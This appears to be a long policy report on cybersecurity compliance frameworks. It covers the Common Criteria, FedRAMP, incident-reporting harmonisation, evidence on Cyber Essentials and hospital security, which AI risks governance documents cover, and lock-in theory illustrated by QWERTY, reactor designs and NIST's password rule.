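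The Orange Book had a single scale of classes, each requiring more security features and closer scrutiny than the one below. ITSEC graded features and scrutiny separately, so a simple device with few features could still undergo a thorough examination. In 1996, the United States, Canada and the four European countries published a replacement, the Common Criteria, which kept ITSEC's separate grading and became an ISO standard in 1999. A government or industry group can write a "protection profile", which states what a type of product, such as a firewall, must do. A laboratory then examines a product at one of seven levels of depth.

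The Common Criteria are closer to a language for writing security requirements than to a list of them. This design let six governments agree without settling what every product should do, but it postponed much of the disagreement. Where no protection profile applied, a vendor could largely choose which claims the laboratory would check, so two firewalls with certificates at the same level might have passed quite different tests.

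### Mutual recognition

In 1998 five countries agreed to accept one another's security certificates. Without such an agreement, a shared standard would have saved vendors little, because every government could still have insisted on using its own laboratory. A broader agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, followed in 2000 and now has about 30 members. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, and the issuing countries periodically inspect one another's certification bodies. Demand from government buyers made the certificates valuable. From 2002, for example, US policy required an evaluation for commercial security products used in national security systems.

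Recognition originally covered the lowest four levels of scrutiny. Some members, above all the United States, lost confidence that a certificate at a given level meant the same thing everywhere. Evaluations were also so slow that a vendor might have replaced a product before its certificate arrived. In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now recognise a certificate in full if the laboratory tested the product against a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories write together. Otherwise they recognise it only up to level two, even if it is a level-four certificate based on the vendor's own claims.

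The members withdrew recognition where they didn't trust the evidence, which partly reversed the harmonisation. European countries went on recognising higher levels among themselves, and the European Union now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, so a regional division has returned. But the narrowing also helped buyers, because those who accept a certificate under a collaborative profile can find out what the laboratory tested.

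The US government tried mutual recognition among its own agencies. Before 2011, each agency reviewed the security of a cloud service for itself, even if another had just done so. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider hires an approved assessor, who tests the service against a selection of NIST's controls. Once one agency has authorised the service, the others can reuse the assessment documents. The conditions for mutual recognition were about as favourable as they could be, with one government, one catalogue of controls, and an instruction from the White House budget office to take part.

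Agencies' reuse of cloud security authorisations grew under FedRAMP. GAO reported in December 2019 that the number of FedRAMP authorisations at 24 large agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years, but 15 of the 24 said they did not always use the programme. One was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it.

The law gives agencies a reason not to rely on each other's security reviews. Each agency remains responsible for the security of its own systems, so an official may have to answer for another agency's mistakes. The first agency to authorise a service also does most of the work, while later ones get most of the savings, so a provider could spend a long time looking for an agency willing to go first. In 2022 Congress told agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. That makes it harder to justify rejecting one, but each agency still decides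 whether to authorise the service for its own use.

### Central coordination

Incident reporting has had the most central coordination but the weakest results. CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, created a Cyber Incident Reporting Council to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal requirements. The council counted 45 requirements, according to testimony from the Edison Electric Institute, EEI (2025), which represents electric companies. Drawing on the council's work, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made eight recommendations in September 2023 and proposed three changes to the law. DHS wanted agencies to adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines, and common rules for when the reporting period begins.

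The recommendations were sensible, but agencies were free to ignore them. By May 2026 DHS had not reported what became of them, according to GAO's July 2026 study. GAO found little progress elsewhere either. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 required DHS to write a harmonisation plan within a year, but the next administration began reviewing the memorandum in March 2025 and paused the work. The review was still under way in June 2026. A voluntary forum for regulators had been inactive since late 2024. The administration promised to streamline the rules in a new national strategy in March 2026, but by July it had not released a plan for carrying out the strategy. GAO also sent questions to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which leads the effort, in September 2025 and June 2026, but got no answers.

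The CIRCIA rule is also late. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for it, proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025. It moved its target to May 2026, then to September after a lapse in government funding forced it to cancel meetings with industry. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, private companies still did not have to report incidents under it.

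Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of writing one definition of an incident for the whole economy. EEI testified that one electric company expected to file about 65,000 reports through 2033 under the proposed rule, while CISA had estimated a little over 200,000 from all organisations combined. The company had an interest in a high figure, but a gap that size suggests that it and CISA read the definition very differently.

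Even a well-drafted rule would not remove the older ones. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* that Congress did not require agencies to withdraw or reduce existing regulations. Other agencies also keep writing their own. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* that forthcoming rules for these contractors will include another reporting duty, though its 72-hour deadline matches CIRCIA's.

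Many people in Washington blame a lack of authority. Independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, have traditionally written their rules without White House approval. Senator Gary Peters told a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that "only Congress has the power" to bring them together. He proposed a bill to create a harmonisation committee that all regulators would have to join. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for banks, supported the bill in a letter, but that Congress ended without passing it.

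The European Union has concentrated on where companies send their reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under several laws, including those on network security, financial services and personal data. The system would pass each report to the right authorities. The proposal allowed about 18 months after the law took effect to set up the system, so even with very quick approval it would not have been working by December 2026. The proposal would also leave most of the underlying duties in place, so a bank could submit everything through one website but would still have to work out which laws an incident falls under and what each authority needs to know.

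### Acceptance and authority

These cases suggest that harmonisation may succeed only if the people who demand the evidence agree to accept a common version of it, or if one body has authority over all of them. The table compares the cases on both conditions and adds the joint incident rule that three federal banking regulators issued in 2021.

| Attempt | Do those who demand evidence accept a common version? | Does one body have authority over them? | Result |
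|---|---|---|---|
| CRI Profile | Partly, as a format for answers | No | Fewer questions, but limited reuse of documents |
| PCI DSS | Yes | No | One set of requirements, five enforcement programmes |
| Common Criteria certificates | Yes, within limits | No | Wide recognition, narrowed in 2014 |
| FedRAMP | Often | Yes, in part | Growing but incomplete reuse |
| Federal incident reporting | Rarely | Not over all agencies | Recommendations and a delayed rule |
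| Joint bank incident rule | Yes | No | One 36-hour rule from three regulators |

Acceptance explains the results fairly well, but authority does not. The card companies were competitors, and nobody could order the sovereign states in the Common Criteria arrangement to agree. The joint bank rule is the most awkward case for those who want a stronger central office, because it dealt with incident reporting, on which the wider federal effort stalled. Warren praised the rule as a product of coordination through the FFIEC, whose members are equals, while asking Congress for a national body that could "compel action".

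The three banking regulators had the advantage of supervising similar institutions for similar reasons and having worked together for decades. They also all wanted reports to give early warning that a bank might be in trouble. But agreement didn't extend far beyond them. The credit union regulator, which also belongs to the FFIEC, chose a 72-hour deadline in 2023 to match CIRCIA, instead of the banks' 36-hour one.

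A central authority is probably more useful when there are many agencies with different purposes, like the 37 that GAO counted. A securities regulator that wants investors informed has little reason to accept a confidential report written for CISA, and discussion won't change that. But FedRAMP's experience suggests that an order from above is not enough if officials still carry the risk of relying on somebody else's work. In February 2025 President Trump gave the White House more control over independent regulators by ordering them to submit their significant rules for its review. The harmonisation work stalled anyway, so a lack of power may not have been the only obstacle.

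Six cases are too few to show whether acceptance explains the successes, particularly since the successful attempts were also narrower. Rules for card data, a firewall or a bank's early warning are easier to agree on than rules for incidents across the whole economy, so narrow scope may explain the successes as much as acceptance does.

CIRCIA may provide a better test, because it allows agencies to accept reports made to each other as well as allowing central direction. An organisation can skip the report to CISA if it already sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time, but only if the two agencies have agreed to share it. GAO notes that CISA intends to explore a single report for financial firms on this basis. The banking regulators' 36-hour notice can be little more than a phone call or an email, while CISA wants a detailed account, so either the regulators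 or CISA would have to change what they ask for.

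## Do more frameworks draw effort away from security itself?

Following a framework takes staff time. The total for several frameworks depends heavily on how much work a team can reuse, which is why crosswalks and mutual recognition matter. Frameworks could also weaken security in ways that barely affect the number of hours spent.

### How effort could be lost

A security team of about a dozen people might work 20,000 hours a year. Following one framework might take 1,000 of those hours, spent matching requirements to existing practice, collecting evidence and answering auditors. If the company must follow ten frameworks and the team can't reuse any work, they would take 10,000 hours, or 50% of the team's year. If the team can reuse its evidence, so that each framework after the first takes only 200 hours, the total would be 2,800 hours, or 14%.

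Real organisations probably fall in between. In the survey that Warren cited to Congress, large banks could reuse 30% of their examination documents. If reuse also cut a team's hours by 30%, each framework after the first would take 700 hours. The table includes that case, as well as a smaller team of two or three people with 4,000 hours.

| Saving on each framework after the first | Hours for ten frameworks | Share of 20,000 hours | Share of 4,000 hours |
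|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50% | 250% |
| 30% | 7,300 | 37% | 183% |
| 80% | 2,800 | 14% | 70% |

Much of the work a framework requires doesn't shrink with the organisation, so the small team struggles even with good reuse, which leaves it 1,200 hours for everything else. Without reuse it can't complete the work, and would have to hire consultants, give up some customers or be less thorough.

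In the example, every compliance hour is lost to security and the size of the team is fixed. In practice, some compliance work is also security work, and a new requirement can persuade executives to pay for more staff. If a framework takes 200 hours but leads the company to hire another engineer, the team gains far more time than it loses.

Rewards can also pull people towards the wrong work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In a simple version of their model, an employee splits effort between two tasks, but the employer can measure only the first. The employee earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. An hour of either task is equally tiring, so even a small bonus draws all the effort to the first. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat wage and rely on the employee's willingness to do some of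 each. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is teachers, who may neglect teaching creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

An auditor can easily check that a company keeps its system logs for a year, but it is much harder to check that somebody reads them carefully enough to notice an intruder. A company that needs a security certificate will therefore prioritize storing logs over reading them. This distortion is smaller when the audited task also helps with work that is harder to check, as when a list of machines drawn up for an auditor also shows engineers what to update.

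Adding frameworks could draw effort toward security or away from it. A new framework that measures something earlier ones missed gives staff a reason to work on it. But if every framework measures the same easily documented things, staff are rewarded more for those things and continue to neglect work that no framework measures.

A third possibility is decoupling, where an organisation changes its policy on paper but not its practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders such as regulators, customers and peers expect them to, and that their approval is valuable even if the structure doesn't improve the work. When the expected structure would disrupt the work, or when outsiders expect incompatible things, an organisation can satisfy them by adopting the structure and leaving daily practice unchanged. Incompatible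 expectations become more likely as frameworks multiply, so this theory gives a reason to expect more decoupling.

Decoupling also makes compliance hours hard to interpret. A company that fills in a policy template might spend 50 hours on a framework instead of 1,000, freeing its engineers for other work. But it gets none of the protection, and its customers may trust a certificate that means little. A survey of hours would make this company look efficient. To find out whether frameworks help, researchers have to measure how security changes after organisations adopt them.

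### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is small enough to evaluate. It has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and timely software updates. Since 2014 the government has required a certificate from suppliers on some contracts. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and an assessor reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

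*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examines whether these five controls deal with the right weaknesses. The team took a random sample of 200 software vulnerabilities from a public list of 10,488 and studied four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality. After reviewing each firm's systems and interviewing its staff, they concluded that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. Two researchers then separately judged how well the controls would deal with each of these. The controls would fully deal with 95 of the 137 (69%), partly deal with 40 (29%) and not deal with the other two.

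These results are predictions that assume nearly perfect use, and the study didn't test them with attacks. Such and colleagues assumed that firms install each update correctly and on time, although they cite evidence that people often don't. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, protection depended on another company releasing a fix, so a firm could do everything right and still be exposed until the fix came out. The study also left out phishing, dishonest insiders and attackers who go after one particular target.

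Official accounts have made the research sound stronger than it is. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) reports that an earlier, 2015 version of the study found 99% of vulnerabilities mitigated. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2015 version found 131 of 200 fully mitigated, or 66%. The higher figure presumably includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated, since the fully and partly mitigated ones together come to 98.5% in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*.

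Badva and colleagues, whose team includes one of the original researchers, studied real breaches using reports from a company that manages security for other organisations. Of the 50 incidents reported, 45 had enough detail to use. For each one, they drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have stopped the attack. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks early, including the ransomware attacks. Once an attacker was further inside, organisations often also needed measures that the scheme leaves out, such as backups, logging and monitoring. The study probably overstates the controls' effect, because the researchers knew how each attack had gone when they decided where a control such as a firewall would have helped. Since every case was a breach, the sample can't show whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches.

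The government's evaluation doesn't settle that either. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the evaluators did not try to measure successful attacks, which are infrequent and which organisations may not want to disclose. Nearly as many uncertified organisations (94%) as certified ones (96%) agreed that they took cybersecurity seriously. The evaluators suspect that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, but the certified ones could have been too.

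The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the certificate. Certification companies sent the survey to their own clients, while researchers telephoned 8,845 other organisations to get 491 interviews. Users of the scheme thought they would have put most of the controls in place without it, with average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for each control. If they are right, certification changed little for them.

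Only 16% of respondents said they first got certified mainly to improve their security, while 35% said a contract required it. We would expect this if decoupling were common, but a company that applies for other reasons can still fix security problems. One large business told the evaluators that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would otherwise have been watching.

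The most impressive figure comes from the cyber insurance that smaller organisations can get free with their certificate. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the insurer's data show that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, a UK minister used this figure as proof that the scheme works. In an earlier comparison, based on claims in 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy.

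A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the certificate may not explain all of it. Organisations that apply for one may already have been more careful. The free policy covers only £25,000, so a company with better insurance elsewhere might claim on that instead. The figures also don't show which of the five controls matter most, which a team with limited hours would want to know.

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth management firm, St James's Place, that required its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80% fewer incidents. This is encouraging because the requirement covered the whole network, not just firms that chose to be certified. But without a similar network for comparison, we can't tell how much incidents would have fallen without the requirement.

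The controls very probably reduce risk. The certificate's added effect is less clear, because it depends on how many organisations would have used the controls without it.

### Hospitals that bought more security

The best-known attempt to connect decoupling with breaches is *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), which followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. The researchers counted how many security technologies each hospital used, from firewalls and encryption to fingerprint scanners. Contrary to their expectations, using more of these technologies did not directly reduce breaches.

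Angst and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "substantive" adopters, hospitals that build a technology into their routines, from "symbolic" adopters, which have it mainly for appearances. Security technology reduced breaches only at the substantive adopters, and even there the benefits took time, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*. At first the symbolic adopters had fewer breaches, according to the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018). In that article, Emily Block, one of the researchers, compares symbolic adopters to people who buy a burglar alarm for the sticker and never switch it on.

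However, nobody visited the hospitals to see what was switched on, so the researchers had no direct measure of symbolic adoption. Instead, they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the years, then tested whether certain characteristics predicted a hospital's group. Most of their predictions held. Small hospitals, for-profit hospitals and those in small chains were more likely to be in the group they called symbolic, but the result for teaching hospitals was the opposite of what they expected. These results fit the theory, but small hospitals may also have less money and fewer specialists, which could affect breaches even if their adoption is not symbolic.

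The breach data also need care. The researchers counted every hospital in a chain as breached when any one of them had a breach, reasoning that most chains share a patient database. The study's 938 breaches are therefore a yearly count of affected hospitals, and one incident can appear many times. The count rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, which a few incidents at large chains could explain. Another team using the same databases had found 234 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515.

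The study is good evidence that buying security products does not guarantee security, but weaker evidence that decoupling is the reason. It provides no direct evidence about the proliferation of frameworks, because a hospital with ten security products might follow only one framework.

### What a second framework adds

None of these studies compares otherwise similar organisations that follow different numbers of frameworks, so none can show whether more frameworks lead to more breaches or to fewer. The existing evidence is a handful of indirect results.

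*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compares incident counts at organisations in the six months before and after they adopted a new method for estimating their risk of attack. Four financial organisations improved least, with 4% to 9% fewer incidents. They were already subject to several regimes, including PCI DSS, ISO/IEC 27001 and the rules of a financial regulator. The researchers think these organisations already had stronger security and therefore less room to improve, which would count in favour of multiple frameworks. But the small gains could also mean that staff were too busy with existing requirements to make much use of a new method. Four organisations in one industry are too few to show which explanation is right, and banks have plenty of reasons to invest in security besides compliance.

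In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 53 of the uncertified organisations used ISO/IEC 27001, a much broader standard, yet 42% of those 53 said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation choose its controls according to its own assessment of risk, so it can hold the certificate without having all five controls in place. A short second framework could identify the missing controls. The sample is small, though, and the answers were self-reported.

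Research on the standards themselves also suggests that one may not be enough. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) examined American standards for tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and found 148 security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed every instruction. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that 36 were present in their own organisations. A second framework could help if it covered problems the first one missed, but not if it was copied from the first, as frameworks often are.

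An extra certificate can even save an organisation time, if its customers accept it in place of their own checks. In the evaluation, 76% of Cyber Essentials users said that being certified made it easier to show customers that their security was adequate, including 17% who said it helped only "to a limited extent". The security manager at Cafcass, a public body that advises the family courts, said the certificate had spared him questionnaires that could take up to four hours each. But one large company said that being certified had never allowed it to skip questions on a customer's questionnaire, and a medium-sized one said certification just gave customers more to check.

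A proper study would also have to establish which frameworks organisations actually follow, because a count of the frameworks that apply to them would include some adopted only on paper. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) starts from the fact that many businesses do not fully comply with the payment card standard. It compares that standard with American health privacy rules and two European laws to see whether stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance. The comparison is difficult because direct figures on implementation were not available for every regime, so the study had to use other indicators.

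Governments often apply a new rule only to companies above a certain size, or only to suppliers on certain contracts. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing companies just inside such a rule with those just outside it, and recording both staff hours and breaches for a few years. If the companies with the extra framework spent more time on compliance and less on testing and repair, and had no fewer breaches, that would be strong evidence that the framework drew effort away from security. Until someone does this, the claim that proliferation has harmed cybersecurity rests mostly on companies' own accounts of how they spend their time.

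### Which AI risks the documents cover

There is no record of AI breaches to compare with the frameworks, so researchers have looked at which subjects the frameworks cover. If attention is limited and the frameworks concentrate on a few subjects, other risks may be getting too little attention.

The main source is Mylius and colleagues' mapping of the AGORA archive, piloted in 2025 and updated in April 2026. For the pilot, CSET and its partners at MIT tested five language models against six human reviewers on only six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page lists the five risks covered by the most documents and the five covered by the fewest.

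| Most documents | Fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The "governance failure" entry in the left-hand column should probably be removed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns on its map that the model did not interpret this category well enough for the result to be reliable. The model also tended to overstate how well documents covered a risk when they contained general language about governance, as nearly all of them do.

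The rest of the pattern is believable. Lawmakers regulated security, privacy and transparency long before modern AI, so they had existing language to borrow. The MIT researchers offer a similar explanation, and add that thin coverage may only mean that a subject is new. The archive's contents also affect which subjects appear well covered. The pilot found that public administration, scientific research and national security were the best-covered sectors, as one would expect from a collection of mostly American government proposals.

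A recent survey gives some idea of whether the thin coverage matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of questions in late 2025. The experts judged that five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 even if people took practical steps to reduce them. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Two of these, environmental harm and concentration of power, are also among the five with the fewest documents. (A financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause that, so the experts were not predicting mass deaths in every case.)

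The crowded security category covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tricking it with planted text. The experts who worried about cyberattacks were rating harm that people could do with AI, which the category doesn't cover. A government could therefore write many documents about protecting AI systems while doing little about the harm the experts rated.

### Eighteen coalitions

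Groups that work on AI security have multiplied too. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026) counts 18 such initiatives, including industry alliances, government programmes and open-source projects. At least six started between April and August 2026. Seven of the 18 work on the security of AI agents, and seven on security standards for models and systems. Only two or three deal with catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons, and only two or three with certification and compliance.

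Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it knows that part of the field best and benefits when people take an interest in it. It also set out to map security initiatives, and would have found different organisations if it had started with biological weapons or loss of control. The figure of two or three is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many groups work on catastrophic risk in total.

The finding about agents is more informative. Six of the seven groups in that area, including OWASP, NIST and the industry coalition CoSAI, belong to the same largely Western network and share several corporate backers, but Zenity found no working group that connects them. The seventh is China's national programme. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives, and Anthropic in eight. If the same few specialists at these companies attend all the meetings, the groups compete for their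 time. But a large company can send different people to each group, and Zenity's list of members doesn't show who does the work.

### Coverage and attention

A document's subject is a weak guide to how people spend their time, so these maps don't show that people are neglecting catastrophic risks because they are busy writing about privacy.

Most coverage of AI risks is shallow. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, the essay that scored 21 instruments, also grouped its results into eight broad areas of risk. In 58% of the combinations of instrument and area, the instrument did not address the risk. In 30% it only mentioned the risk, in 10% it had substantive provisions, and in 2% it also had a means of enforcing them. About seven in ten of the cases where an instrument addressed a risk were therefore only mentions. Nearly all of the enforceable provisions were in two European laws, the AI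 Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A company may therefore spend less time on a hundred documents that mention privacy than on one law under which it can be fined.

The amount of text is also a poor guide to the amount of work. A framework might spend ten pages on passwords and access rights, which a competent company dealt with years ago, and one sentence on testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. That testing could take a team of specialists months. Some work never appears in a public framework, because a company does it on its own initiative or keeps it secret.

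Even an accurate count of the documents on each subject would not show that one subject had taken effort from another. Privacy lawyers don't usually have the skills to test for biological risks, so reducing their work would not supply more biologists. Competition for staff time is more likely where the same people do both jobs. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities may also have to write up the results for several regulators, and any loss of testing time would appear in that engineer's timesheet long before it appeared in an archive of documents. Frontier developers could publish how many hours such staff spend on testing and how many on reporting. Outsiders would learn more from those figures than from sorting another thousand documents by subject.

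## When does a weak standard become hard to replace?

A company may keep a framework that requires the wrong controls when it ought to switch to a better one, because quality isn't its only concern. It also cares which certificate its customers recognise and which requirements its auditors and new staff already know, and these depend on what other companies have chosen. Economists call the gain that one adopter gets from others adopting the same standard a network effect. The effect is weaker for security standards than for telephones, which would be useless if only one existed. An organisation could still use ISO/IEC 27001 to manage its security if nobody else had heard of it, but the certificate wouldn't win any customers.

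Network effects can produce lock-in, where people keep a standard because leaving it is costly, even though a better one exists.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur described the best-known model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each also gains more from choosing a technology the more earlier adopters it has.

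Suppose a company prefers standard A by 5 points and gains 1 point for each company already using the same standard. If B is ahead by three companies, that lead is worth only 3 points, so the company still chooses A. If B is ahead by six, the company chooses B. B's lead must exceed the strength of the company's preference divided by the gain per fellow adopter, which here is 5 ÷ 1 = 5 companies. Likewise, a company that prefers B by 5 points chooses A only if A leads by more than five companies.

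While the lead is small, each company picks the standard it prefers, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Eventually it passes five by chance, which with these numbers takes 36 adopters on average. From then on both kinds of company choose the leader, and the other standard never gains another adopter. Somebody who knew every company's preferences could predict that one standard would take over, but not which one.

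A good crosswalk makes lock-in much less likely. If evidence prepared for A mostly counts towards B as well, a company loses little by choosing the less popular standard. Suppose the crosswalk cuts the gain per fellow adopter from 1 point to 0.1. B must then lead by more than 50 adopters (5 ÷ 0.1) before a company that prefers A chooses B, and the average wait for lock-in rises to about 2,600 adopters. In an industry of a few hundred companies, both standards would very probably survive. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) treats such "converters" as an alternative to negotiating a common standard, following a leader or leaving adopters to converge by themselves.

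A standard can win even if it would be worth less than its rival once widely used. Suppose every company agrees that A is worth 10 points to its first user and B is worth 5, but each new user adds 1 point to A's value and would add 2 to B's. The first company chooses A, and so does every company after it. The 21st finds that A is worth 30 points and B still only 5, although B would be worth 45 if the first 20 had chosen it. Each company took the better option available to it at the time. A subsidy of 20 points for adopting B would now change no company's choice, while one of 26 would lead every new adopter to choose B. For this reason, Arthur warned that governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance are on a "razor-edge".

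The result depends on the gains continuing to grow. If they level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. The gains seem likely to level off for certificates, since a company benefits when auditors and customers first become familiar with a certificate but gains little from its ten-thousandth holder.

In Arthur's model, adopters can't switch once they have chosen. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether firms already using an old standard would move together to a better one. They found that identical firms with full information would switch, but firms unsure of each other's preferences may all keep the old standard even if they would all prefer to switch.

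For example, two firms might each gain 4 points if both switched, while a firm that switched alone would lose 6. Each firm will switch only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will follow, so if both are only 50% confident, neither switches. They could solve this by talking, which is one use of a standards committee. Talking helps less when the firms disagree about which standard is better, and in Farrell and Saloner's analysis it could make a switch less likely.

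Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered a gradual change between standards. The first firms to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which can delay a good change. Newcomers can also rush to a new standard and leave existing users stranded with the old one. A company that has just paid for a certificate has reason to worry about both problems.

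### The keyboard and the reactor

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave economists their most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the 1880s other makers had found ways to avoid the jams. Some sold a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But in the 1890s the industry settled on Remington's QWERTY layout.

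David's explanation is that typists had begun to learn touch typing on Remingtons. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and students wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY encouraged more. Relearning a layout was also hard for typists, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. QWERTY's early lead was small, with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

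David argued that the industry had chosen badly, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout earned back the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold their argument for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes how they tracked down a copy of the Navy report.

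The Navy's study was not very good. Fourteen typists improved by 75% after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group, so some of the QWERTY typists' early progress counted toward their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. They also found a report that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

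They preferred a 1950s study for the US General Services Administration. Ten typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on a Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This was a fairer comparison, but all 20 already knew QWERTY. The study is therefore good evidence that retraining them wasn't worthwhile, as a believer in lock-in would expect, but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

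Liebowitz and Margolis are more persuasive about the 1880s. Typists on rival machines took part in many public speed contests and sometimes won, so QWERTY did face serious competition. They also point out that few people change their computer's layout, though anyone can now do so for almost nothing. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) offers a plausible reason. It describes a man who gave up on a Dvorak keyboard because he would have had to load drivers again on each Windows machine he used.

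Later research hasn't settled the argument. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested claims about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for David and Arthur. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for two lasting misconceptions. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in laboratory markets where participants stayed stuck on an inferior product. However, people in a laboratory don't have years of training to lose. QWERTY has clearly outlived the problem it was designed to solve, but nobody has shown that typists are much worse off using it.

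Robin Cowan's 1990 study examines a more expensive choice, the design of nuclear power reactors. Most of the world's reactors use ordinary water to cool the core, and Cowan traced this to the US Navy, which developed such a design for submarines in the early 1950s. American manufacturers then adapted it for power stations, and government support helped them sell it abroad. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it harder for others to catch up. Nuclear Engineering International also attributes the choice largely to factors other than the technology itself, and notes that gas-cooled reactors had at first seemed likely to dominate.

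This fits Arthur's model well, because reactors improve with use and are very expensive to replace. It is still hard to say whether light-water reactors were the wrong choice. Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, some with severe delays, and eventually ordered a light-water plant too. The gas-cooled design may have been worse, or its builders may have had too little practice.

### The password rule

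Cybersecurity has a clearer case of a weak rule, because its own publisher, NIST, rejected it. Bill Burr of NIST wrote advice on passwords in 2003, and it appeared in *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), which NIST's records date to June 2004. Burr recommended that passwords mix different kinds of characters and that users change them every 90 days, according to *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017).

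There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter passwords in lower case. If each character can be any of the 94 on a standard keyboard, there are about 6 quadrillion, or nearly 30,000 times as many. That would make passwords much harder to guess if people chose characters at random, but people who have to include three digits often just add "123" to the end, and attackers know to try that early.

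Requiring regular password changes had a similar flaw. NIST later explained that people choose weaker passwords if they know they will soon have to replace them. The replacement is often the old password with a number increased by one, so an attacker who has the old password can easily guess the new one.

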